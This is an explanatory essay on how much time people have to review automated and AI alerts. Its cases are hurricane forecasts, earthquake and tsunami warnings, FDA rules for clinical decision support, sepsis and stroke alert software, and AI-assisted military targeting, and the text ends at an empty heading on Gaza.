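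To draw the cone on hurricane maps, the NHC finds the radius that contained two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years for each forecast hour. It draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position and shades the area the circles sweep across. The centre of the storm should therefore be outside the circle about a third of the time, and damaging wind and floods can extend well beyond it. The radius for each forecast hour is the same for every storm in an ocean basin all season, even when model forecasts diverge far more for one storm than another.

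Two-thirds is an unusually low percentage for a safety limit. If the errors followed a circular normal distribution, a circle containing 90% of them would be 1.45 times as wide, or about 90 nautical miles at 48 hours instead of 62. The real figure could be larger because a few forecasts have very large errors.

Forecasters must publish a forecast based on 12:00 conditions at 15:00, but the main US physics-based model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. They therefore use the 06:00 run, shifted to match the storm's current position. Waiting an hour for the newer run would give the public an hour less warning.

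### AI track guidance in 2025 and 2026

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and they run much faster than physics-based models. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used them in its operational forecasts in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes that season as largely experimental. Forecasters treated AI output as one more piece of guidance and learned its strengths and weaknesses as they used it.

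In the 2025 verification, Google DeepMind's model had smaller average track errors than the official Atlantic forecast at every interval up to 96 hours, and in the eastern Pacific it was clearly better from 48 hours on. The official forecast was slightly better at 120 hours in the Atlantic, but that comparison rests on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so a small difference means little. These results don't quite support Hogsett's other statement, that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model.

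Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the model can give an extra day of warning. In the Atlantic in 2025, it did so relative to the leading European physics-based model. Its position error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the European model's 65.2 at 48 hours. But the official forecast's error reached 66.5 nautical miles at about 63 hours, so the gain over the forecast the public already had was about nine hours.

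Forecasters followed DeepMind's model more closely as its record grew. In October 2025, they predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the top of the scale, while it was still a Category 1 storm. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes that forecast largely to DeepMind's projections. A year later, forecasters kept their predictions for Hurricane Isaias close to the model's from the start. Conventional models first projected a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), while DeepMind's projected one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore.

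Isaias was a good result, but it was almost the only Atlantic test. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms for the year, only one of which became a hurricane. The Pacific was much busier. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts.

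So the forecasters' review made the average track slightly less accurate than the AI's, much as the people in the face-matching experiment did worse than their aid. But the forecasters are partly aiming for a steady track. A model's track can swing from side to side with each new run, and a county can't start an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and start again. The NHC therefore moves its track gradually and knowingly gives up some accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller errors overall but its track jumped about, while the official track shifted steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the figures, thinks the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

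Average errors also can't show whether forecasters made the forecast better or worse when they departed from the model. That would require comparing the forecasters' tracks with the model's in only those cases.

Checking the AI is hard because it gives no physical reasoning to inspect. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told KJZZ that depending on it makes forecasters uneasy because they like to know why an answer is right. They can compare it with physics-based models, which tend to make different errors. In 2026, the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts that its staff use as a reference, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That has weakened the check a little, since any agreement between those blends and the AI now comes partly from the AI's own forecast.

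### Earthquakes leave no time for review

A hurricane forecaster has three hours to review a model, but earthquake warning systems have only seconds, because they detect a rupture that has already begun and send a warning meant to arrive before the shaking.

The most damaging earthquake waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second. If software needs 5 seconds from the start of the rupture to detect it, estimate its size and send an alert, the waves have already travelled 17.5 km, and everyone inside that radius gets no warning. Someone 50 km away gets about 9 seconds, enough to crouch under a table. If the software waits another 5 seconds for a better estimate, that person gets only 4 seconds, and the area without any warning is four times as large. Adding a 10-second human check to the original 5 seconds would leave that person with no warning.

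Waiting would improve the estimate because a large earthquake takes time to grow. A magnitude 8 rupture may grow for about a minute, and in its first seconds it can look like a much smaller one. In *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018), Minson, Meier and colleagues worked out the consequences for an ideal system with no computing or transmission delay, assuming that nobody can predict an earthquake's final size from its beginning. Strong shaking requires an earthquake that is either close or very large. Waves from a close earthquake arrive almost at once. For a large earthquake further away, the system must wait for the rupture to grow before it can justify forecasting strong shaking, while the waves are already travelling.

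Users who want alerts only for strong shaking therefore get short warnings or none. Those who accept alerts for weak shaking get longer warnings, because the forecast passes their threshold while the rupture is still small, but they also take cover for many earthquakes that never become dangerous. A follow-up by Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, found that even a correct magnitude and location leave much uncertainty about the shaking at any one place. For people who can tolerate false alarms, the best strategy was again to set the threshold well below the level that causes damage.

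Public earthquake alerts in Japan and on the US West Coast go out automatically. In January 2018, the Japanese system mistook two small, distant earthquakes for one larger event and warned the Tokyo region. But an unnecessary alert does little harm, because the recommended action takes little effort and is over within a minute, while waiting for a human reviewer would make nearly every correct alert useless. The designers therefore have to do the reviewing in advance, when they set the alert threshold.

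### Why tsunami centres keep a scientist on duty

A tsunami in water 4,000 metres deep travels at about 710 km/h, so a coast 4,000 km from the earthquake has more than five hours before it arrives. If evacuation takes three hours, a scientist can spend several minutes checking the earthquake's location and size, send a first message, and then revise it as readings arrive from tide gauges and deep-ocean buoys. A few minutes of checking are worthwhile because evacuating a coastline closes ports and hospitals and puts people on the roads, which is far more disruptive than crouching under a table. The US tsunami warning centres therefore have staff on duty around the clock.

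On a coast close to the earthquake, the tsunami may arrive within half an hour, so forecasters must again trade accuracy for speed. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning about three minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011 off north-eastern Japan. It had to use an early magnitude estimate of 7.9, but the true magnitude was about 9. The warning predicted waves of 6 metres in Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres in neighbouring Iwate and Fukushima. Twenty-eight minutes after the earthquake, the agency raised the Miyagi figure to at least 10 metres, but by then power cuts prevented some people from hearing the update.

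The agency has since changed the wording of its first warning. If an earthquake may be too large for the early magnitude to be reliable, the agency now describes the expected wave as "huge" and gives a height in metres only when it has better data. A less specific warning can go out early without misleading people. A figure such as 3 metres gave people behind a 5-metre wall a reason to stay where they were.

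### What a lower threshold does to the reviewer

When a person reviews each alert, the extra false alarms from a lower threshold take up the reviewer's time and may delay the review of a real alert. The public measures don't record either effect.

Take the duty officer at the mountain road, with 60 seconds to review each alert, and suppose that checking one takes the full 60 seconds. During a storm, the software raises two real alarms and ten false ones an hour, at random moments. The officer is busy 20% of the time. By the standard formula for a queue with a fixed service time, a new alert waits on average

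*W* = *ρS* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

where *S* is the time per review and *ρ* the share of time the officer is busy. This gives 7.5 seconds.

The engineers then lower the threshold so that alerts arrive 20 seconds earlier, and false alarms rise to 40 an hour. The officer is now busy 70% of the time, and alerts wait an average of 70 seconds. That is over 60 seconds longer than before, which more than cancels the 20 seconds gained. The officer might keep up by checking each alert less thoroughly, but would then catch fewer of the false ones. Without a reviewer, warnings would have gone out the full 20 seconds earlier.

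Weather services avoid part of this problem by issuing alerts in stages. During a tornado watch, which covers a group of counties for several hours, people need only stay alert. The warning comes later, for a much smaller area, and people there need to take shelter. Each stage has an accuracy tolerance suited to what people have to do. An approval queue could work similarly. An early, uncertain alert would call a second officer to the desk, and the system would request a decision on the barriers only once another sensor had detected the flow.

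## Do clinicians have time to check an urgent AI alert?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, assumes that clinicians usually don't have time to check an urgent AI alert. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the test of independent review because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to check the basis of the recommendation. Evidence from hospitals varies by condition. Sepsis alerts often arrive hours ahead but are hard to check. Stroke alerts leave only minutes, but a specialist can quickly read the scan they point to.

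### FDA's test of independent review

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't direct it.
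4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these is a device, and FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. The time-critical rule therefore denies urgent alerts an exemption that depends on a person being able to check the output. It doesn't ban the alerts or set a minimum review time.

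Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that FDA's 2022 guidance put time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Critics objected that Congress had written no such condition. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson thought the rule was too restrictive for both developers and doctors. In January 2026, FDA moved the time-critical condition to the fourth criterion, where it at least follows from the wording of the law, because a doctor who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation can't review it independently.

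The law firm Covington concludes that FDA's overall approach hasn't changed. But FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions can't benefit from this change because it fails the fourth criterion.

FDA gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA oversees the program as a device if it predicts risk over the next 24 hours, but doesn't intend to enforce the rules if it predicts future risk in general. At a public briefing in March, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the 24-hour version leaves the clinician too little time to consider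 the basis of the recommendation. He added that some programs predicting harm within 24 hours might still avoid this oversight, and that use in acute care doesn't by itself determine whether it applies.

So 24 hours isn't a threshold, and FDA hasn't given another. Covington had already pointed out that the agency left "time critical" undefined. Some of FDA's time-critical examples are surprisingly slow. One is software that predicts a hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, which a nurse could presumably review the same morning. FDA also doesn't recommend specific usability tests to show that clinicians can review an output independently. European law on human oversight doesn't specify a number of minutes either.

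The length of a forecast is a poor guide to how long a doctor has to review it. Suppose that heart attacks among flagged patients are spread evenly over the next 24 hours, that a doctor needs 30 minutes to review the prediction, and that treatment takes another two hours to arrange and take effect. About 10% of the heart attacks will happen too soon for the doctor to prevent. If the forecast covers only six hours, 42% will. A regulator could limit that percentage, but would need to know how long review and treatment take.

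FDA justifies its rule partly by stating that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. For this it cites only a 2004 conference paper by the engineer M. L. Cummings. Later experiments give the claim mixed support. In the pathology study, participants did not abandon right answers for wrong advice more often under a countdown.

### Measuring lead time for sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has no single deadline for treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so a late response is usually still useful, though less so than an early one.

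Sepsis researchers usually measure lead time from the alert to the moment when the patient first meets a formal definition of sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures at 10:00 and antibiotics at 10:30. The software raises an alert at 11:00, and the patient's organ function deteriorates enough to meet the definition at 13:00. The published lead time would be two hours, even though the doctor had suspected an infection an hour before the alert and had already ordered the treatment it was meant to prompt.

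It is better to compare the time of the alert with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen). An alert that comes before that sign gives the clinician extra time.

The usual research definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, depends on clinicians' behaviour. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Studies that use this definition therefore miss patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated, although an alert could have helped them most.

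The measured lead time also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients and found a median lead time of 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, 4.5 hours under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, and 1.4 hours under the one used for public health surveillance.

Comparisons across models are even less reliable. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a systematic review, found that models predicting sepsis more than four hours ahead were, on average, slightly more accurate than models predicting it up to four hours ahead, although longer forecasts should be harder. The difference was well within the statistical uncertainty, and the studies defined their prediction windows differently, so the result can't show how much accuracy models lose by predicting an hour earlier.

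### Alerts that follow the doctor

In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. The median lead time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no warning before sepsis began.

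The model's measured sensitivity also depended on the timing of its alerts. It raised an alert at some point for 2,253 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis (41%), but its sensitivity was 14.7% when Ostermayer and colleagues counted only alerts within a six-hour window.

One reason is that the first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that checked for this using the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. The first Epic model scored 0.62 overall but 0.47 on predictions made before treatment began, so it couldn't identify the patients whom doctors hadn't already found.

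Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and neighbouring areas without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts couldn't influence their orders. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. This didn't fall when they removed predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed predictions made after the first lactate order. Doctors often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, so the model still seems to get some of its accuracy from their suspicion, though far less than the first version did.

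Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version in live use at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset:

| Health system | Median lead time before sepsis onset | Median lead time before clinicians suspected sepsis | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
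| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 7.3 h | 7.1 h | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 h | 3.4 h | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 1.9 h | 1.4 h | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 4.2 h | 3.2 h | 20% |

Wong and colleagues consider these lead times long enough to re-examine a patient, order tests or start treatment. That is reasonable for the patients the model flagged, but the medians leave out the 40% it missed. If missed patients counted as having zero minutes of warning, as unwarned places do in US tornado statistics, the median warning at Emory would fall from 1.9 hours before onset to less than 42 minutes. The results also exclude patients who met the sepsis definition within the first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

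Live use may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, so a large distortion is less likely.

### How quickly clinicians answer

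Even when an alert gives hours of warning, clinicians have to fit checking it around their other work. In 2022, researchers published results from five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

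Almost half of these alerts went unopened for more than an hour, a delay that would use up much of the shorter lead times in the table. At Emory, the median alert came 84 minutes before clinicians suspected sepsis. If a doctor took an hour to open it, the alert could bring treatment forward by at most 24 minutes, and examining the patient would take up some of that time. This is only a rough estimate, because TREWS and the Epic model are different systems used in different hospitals.

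TREWS's designers gave up some lead time to get this response. At clinicians' request, the version in one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This reduced false alarms, and people are more likely to open alerts that are usually worth opening. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, mentions a large health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The 13% and 89% figures come from different workflows and may count different things, so the gap can't all be due to differences in accuracy.

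The number of alerts explains much of the difficulty. Staff wouldn't have time to review them all, even though each patient might have hours to spare. Dutta and colleagues found that the second Epic model would have flagged 21% of all visits, or about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. At ten minutes per patient, the reviews would take clinicians about 42 hours a day, 37 of them on patients without sepsis.

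A hospital can silence repeat alerts for a set period, such as eight hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculate that this would substantially reduce the number of alerts. Silencing repeats wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, and staff would need another way to notice a patient who deteriorated during those eight hours.

### Do fast answers save lives?

The TREWS researchers monitored 590,736 patients and compared outcomes for the 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. This excluded alerts that came after a doctor had already started treatment. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

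Nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Freethink gives the example of a small or overwhelmed team, which might answer alerts late and also provide worse care. Alerts for patients with obvious symptoms might also be confirmed faster, and doctors may know better how to treat those patients.

An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis are on well-staffed wards, where 10% die, and 1,000 are on overstretched wards, where 17% die. The alert has no effect on any patient's survival. Staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on the well-staffed wards and 40% on the overstretched wards. Among patients whose alerts are confirmed within three hours, 148 of 1,200 die (12.3%), compared with 122 of 800 (15.3%) among the rest. Mortality is 19% lower in the group with faster confirmation,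 even though confirming alerts faster did not prevent any deaths.

The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, which deals with part of the problem. Workload is harder to adjust for because hospital records seldom show how busy a nurse was at a particular moment. The result is still encouraging, since earlier antibiotics could plausibly save lives, but 18.7% is better read as an upper estimate of the benefit. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, which overstates the evidence.

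### Trials of sepsis alerts

The largest trial tested a much simpler alert. In the SCREEN trial, researchers switched on electronic sepsis screening in 45 wards across five Saudi hospitals, adding five randomly chosen wards every two months so they could compare wards with and without it over the same period. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that screening reduced in-hospital deaths within 90 days among 60,055 patients. The relative reduction was about 15%.

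Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) notes that the alert used the qSOFA score, which counts three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. A nurse can check all three at the bedside in a couple of minutes. The trial shows that a prompt, checkable alert can save lives, but it gives no direct evidence for machine-learning scores. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists possible harms, including overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

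Trials of machine-learning alerts have mostly measured how quickly patients are treated. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when clinicians had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. The gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points by three hours, which suggests that the alert mainly sped up treatment that most patients would have received anyway.

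The first Epic model also had a positive result in a trial, despite its poor lead time. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 experiment by Tarabichi and colleagues with 598 emergency patients. Clinicians saw the alerts for 285 of them, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. An alert that adds no new information can still remind a doctor to act, or bring in a pharmacist who prepares the drug. It then helps clinicians carry out a decision faster without giving them more time to make it.

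Newer trials try to exclude alerts that arrive after treatment has begun. Veeva's record of the SEPTIC trial, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, lists 25,668 participants in four groups, with alerts to nurses and to prescribing clinicians as separate interventions. Prescribers get no alert for patients who already have an order for sepsis treatment. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) covers a trial in four children's emergency departments that used machine-learning models to identify children at high risk who weren't yet in shock. The hypothesis was that more children would receive treatment before shock began. Both trials are designed to test whether an alert changes care while there is still time to change it, which an AUROC can't show.

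### Stroke software and the specialist's phone

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries that supply the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot with a catheter, in a procedure called thrombectomy, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits.

Image triage software brings a scan to a specialist's attention sooner. When a patient with a suspected stroke has a CT scan of the brain's arteries, the software analyses the images within minutes. If it detects a likely blockage, it sends an alert and a preview of the scan to the specialist's phone. Meanwhile, the scan stays in the radiologist's ordinary queue.

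This software can't qualify for FDA's exemption, however much time the specialist has, because the first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images. FDA created a device category for such software in 2018, when it authorised a product from Viz.AI. The category's rules allow the software to prioritise scans and notify clinicians, but not to remove a scan from the queue or mark a location on the original image. Every patient still gets standard care, including the ordinary reading of the scan. If the specialist ignores the alert, the patient loses the time it might have saved.

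Manufacturers must provide performance tests showing that the software triages effectively, for example by getting clinicians to review urgent scans sooner. In the evidence for Viz.AI's product, the software notified a specialist in about 7 minutes, compared with about 59 minutes in ordinary care. On 300 scans, it detected about 88% of the blockages and correctly raised no alert for about 90% of the scans without one.

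Time to notification covers only the period until the message arrives, before anyone has looked at the scan or treated the patient. Many later products have only had to show a processing time similar to that of a product already on the market, which is even weaker evidence of how quickly people respond.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied four stroke centres in the Houston area that switched on the software in a random order. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from hospital arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes).

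That is a real gain, but it is only about a fifth of the 52 minutes in the notification figures. Part of the difference is probably that large stroke centres already respond fast, often with a specialist waiting for the scan. Even with an alert, the team also still has to examine the patient, prepare the room and move the patient into it.

The trial found no significant improvement in patients' ability to live independently, but it was too small to detect one. *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (Saver, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) estimated that restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner would leave about 39 in every 1,000 successfully treated patients less disabled. At that rate, restoring it 11.2 minutes sooner would help about 29 in 1,000. A trial would need thousands of participants to distinguish that benefit from chance.

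### Checking a scan and checking a score

A stroke specialist who receives an alert can open the scan and look for the blockage. The evidence is already in that one scan, and the specialist can usually judge it in a few minutes. Because the software doesn't mark the original image, the specialist has to find the problem independently, which reduces the temptation to agree with a highlighted spot.

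A false alarm therefore takes little time to rule out. If 10 in every 100 suspected strokes involve a large blockage, an AI with the accuracy given above would raise about 9 correct alerts and 9 false ones. At three minutes a scan, checking the false ones would take a specialist 27 minutes for every 100 patients.

Doctors have no equivalent of the scan for checking a sepsis alert. Fever, fast breathing and a raised heart rate fit many other conditions, including the one that brought the patient to hospital. A doctor who receives a high score has to examine the patient, read the recent notes and often order more tests. A blood culture can take a day or more to grow, and some patients with sepsis never have a positive one. Doctors therefore often have to start antibiotics before anyone can tell whether the alert was right. An extra hour of lead time helps only if the doctor can check something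 useful in that hour.

FDA lists both stroke and sepsis alarms as examples of time-critical alerts. But a specialist who has five minutes to look at a scan may be better able to check an alert than a ward doctor who has three hours, but has a score of 37 to interpret and 20 other patients to care for.

Stroke software misses roughly 12% of blockages, and checking its alerts quickly doesn't help those patients. A specialist reviews the scans that the software flags, while the missed cases wait in the radiologist's ordinary queue. FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt came. If staff begin to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the scan is clear, those patients could wait longer than they would have before the hospital bought the software.

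For sepsis, designers can make some alerts easier to check by showing the measurements behind the score. A nurse who sees "breathing rate 26, blood pressure 92, newly confused" instead of "sepsis risk 37" has three things to recheck. The FDA recommends presenting the most decision-relevant information first, with further detail available. Showing what drove the score is harder when a model combines hundreds of inputs, because the three most abnormal readings may not be what raised it.

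## How much human review do AI-generated military targets get?

No armed force has published measured review times for AI-generated targets. The few available figures range from about 20 seconds to about a minute per decision, and come from an accident inquiry and from officers who described their own work.

Review times are short for different reasons. An air-defence crew has to decide before the incoming missile arrives. When staff are preparing a list of buildings to bomb, their commanders set the deadline and could give them another day.

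### Incoming missiles

The speed of an incoming missile limits how long a crew can think before shooting at it. Suppose a radar detects a missile 50 km away, flying at 700 metres per second, and the battery has to destroy it at least 10 km out. The missile reaches that point after 57 seconds. If the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there and the software takes 7 seconds to classify the target, the crew has a review window of 40 seconds, and the missile hits if they do nothing. Against a missile twice as fast, the window is 12 seconds.

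Some planned defences would leave even less time. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, on a space-based interceptor meant to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Detection, classification and the interceptor's flight must all fit into that time. Michael told senators that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, needs updating.

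The best-documented failure of human review in air defence happened in Kuwait in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

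The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had very little to check the software's answer against:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. The Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent, according to a passage from the official summary in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
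- The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic query, which friendly aircraft normally do. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, which seemed to its crew to be working.
- The battery was operating in "autonomous mode". This meant that it was working apart from its headquarters because its communications equipment hadn't arrived, not that it fired without human approval. The crew therefore couldn't see the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area.

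The crew had also trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have spent part of their minute waiting for more data.

The British and American inquiries emphasised different causes. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the Board's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame, and the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including the battery's doctrine and training. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado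 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These findings are compatible, because a crew can follow a poor procedure correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

MIT Technology Review reports that a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success over the whole campaign because it shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But the task force criticised Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. The sky over Iraq was instead full of friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the number of missiles Patriot shot down.

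The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted two friendly-fire incidents, or 18% of Patriot's engagements. One involved a U.S. Navy fighter. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes the main human failing as a loss of effective control, because in practice the automated system was making decisions that belonged to the operators.

SpaceNews reports that the task force recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. That would have been practical in the Tornado case, when the crew had a minute. With a 12-second window, the designers would have to do most of the reviewing in advance, as they do for earthquake alerts.

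### Targets on a list

Listing a building as a target doesn't create a deadline for striking it. The US military's standard cycle for planning a day's air strikes takes 72 hours, most of it spent coordinating aircraft and crews. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) argues that AI could shorten the cycle considerably.

Emerging targets fall in between. A missile launcher that has just left a tunnel may drive away within minutes, so its reported position becomes less reliable with time. The commander can still keep a drone overhead or let the launcher go. Letting it go may have serious consequences, but because it is possible, the length of the review window is partly the organisation's choice.

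The main US software for AI-assisted targeting is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map; Centcom's version used 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything in satellite or drone footage that looks like a target, and a person is supposed to validate the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit the target, using criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen. Language models help analysts search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

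An "AI-generated target" can be an object that nobody had noticed before the AI found it, or an old database entry that the AI moved up a list. A reviewer mainly needs to check whether a new object has been identified correctly, or whether the description in an old entry is still true.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The most-quoted claim about Maven is that 20 people using it did work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises. CSIS dates the comparison to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. The corps's result came from an exercise and the earlier unit's from a war, and the comparison doesn't include how many targets either group got wrong.

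Probasco's 2024 study of the corps also reported its goal of making 1,000 good decisions on targets in an hour. That would give a single decision-maker 3.6 seconds for each one. But many people share the work, and the time available for each decision grows with their number:

| People sharing the work | Working time available per decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 72 seconds |
| 200 | 12 minutes |
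| 2,000 | 2 hours |

The time each person has per target also depends on how the organisation divides the work. If 20 people work in five stages, with four at each stage, each person has 14.4 seconds per target. If one commander must approve every target at the end, that commander has 3.6 seconds per target, however many people worked on it earlier.

The hourly rate also isn't enough to work out how long a target spends under review. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average time in a process is the number of items in it divided by the rate at which they leave. If 1,000 targets leave every hour, each takes half an hour on average when 500 are in progress, and a day when 24,000 are. The corps's goal counts rejected targets as well as accepted ones, so 1,000 decisions needn't mean 1,000 strikes. A reviewer could reasonably reject an obviously bad target in three seconds.

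In 2024, the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that a US targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the officer's time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds, though other people had probably examined the targets first. Manson also reported that Maven correctly identified a tank in images about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for the corps's soldiers. The software has improved since then.

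In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The attacks averaged one target every 86 seconds, but nobody had to review targets at that pace, because planners had chosen many of them beforehand.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

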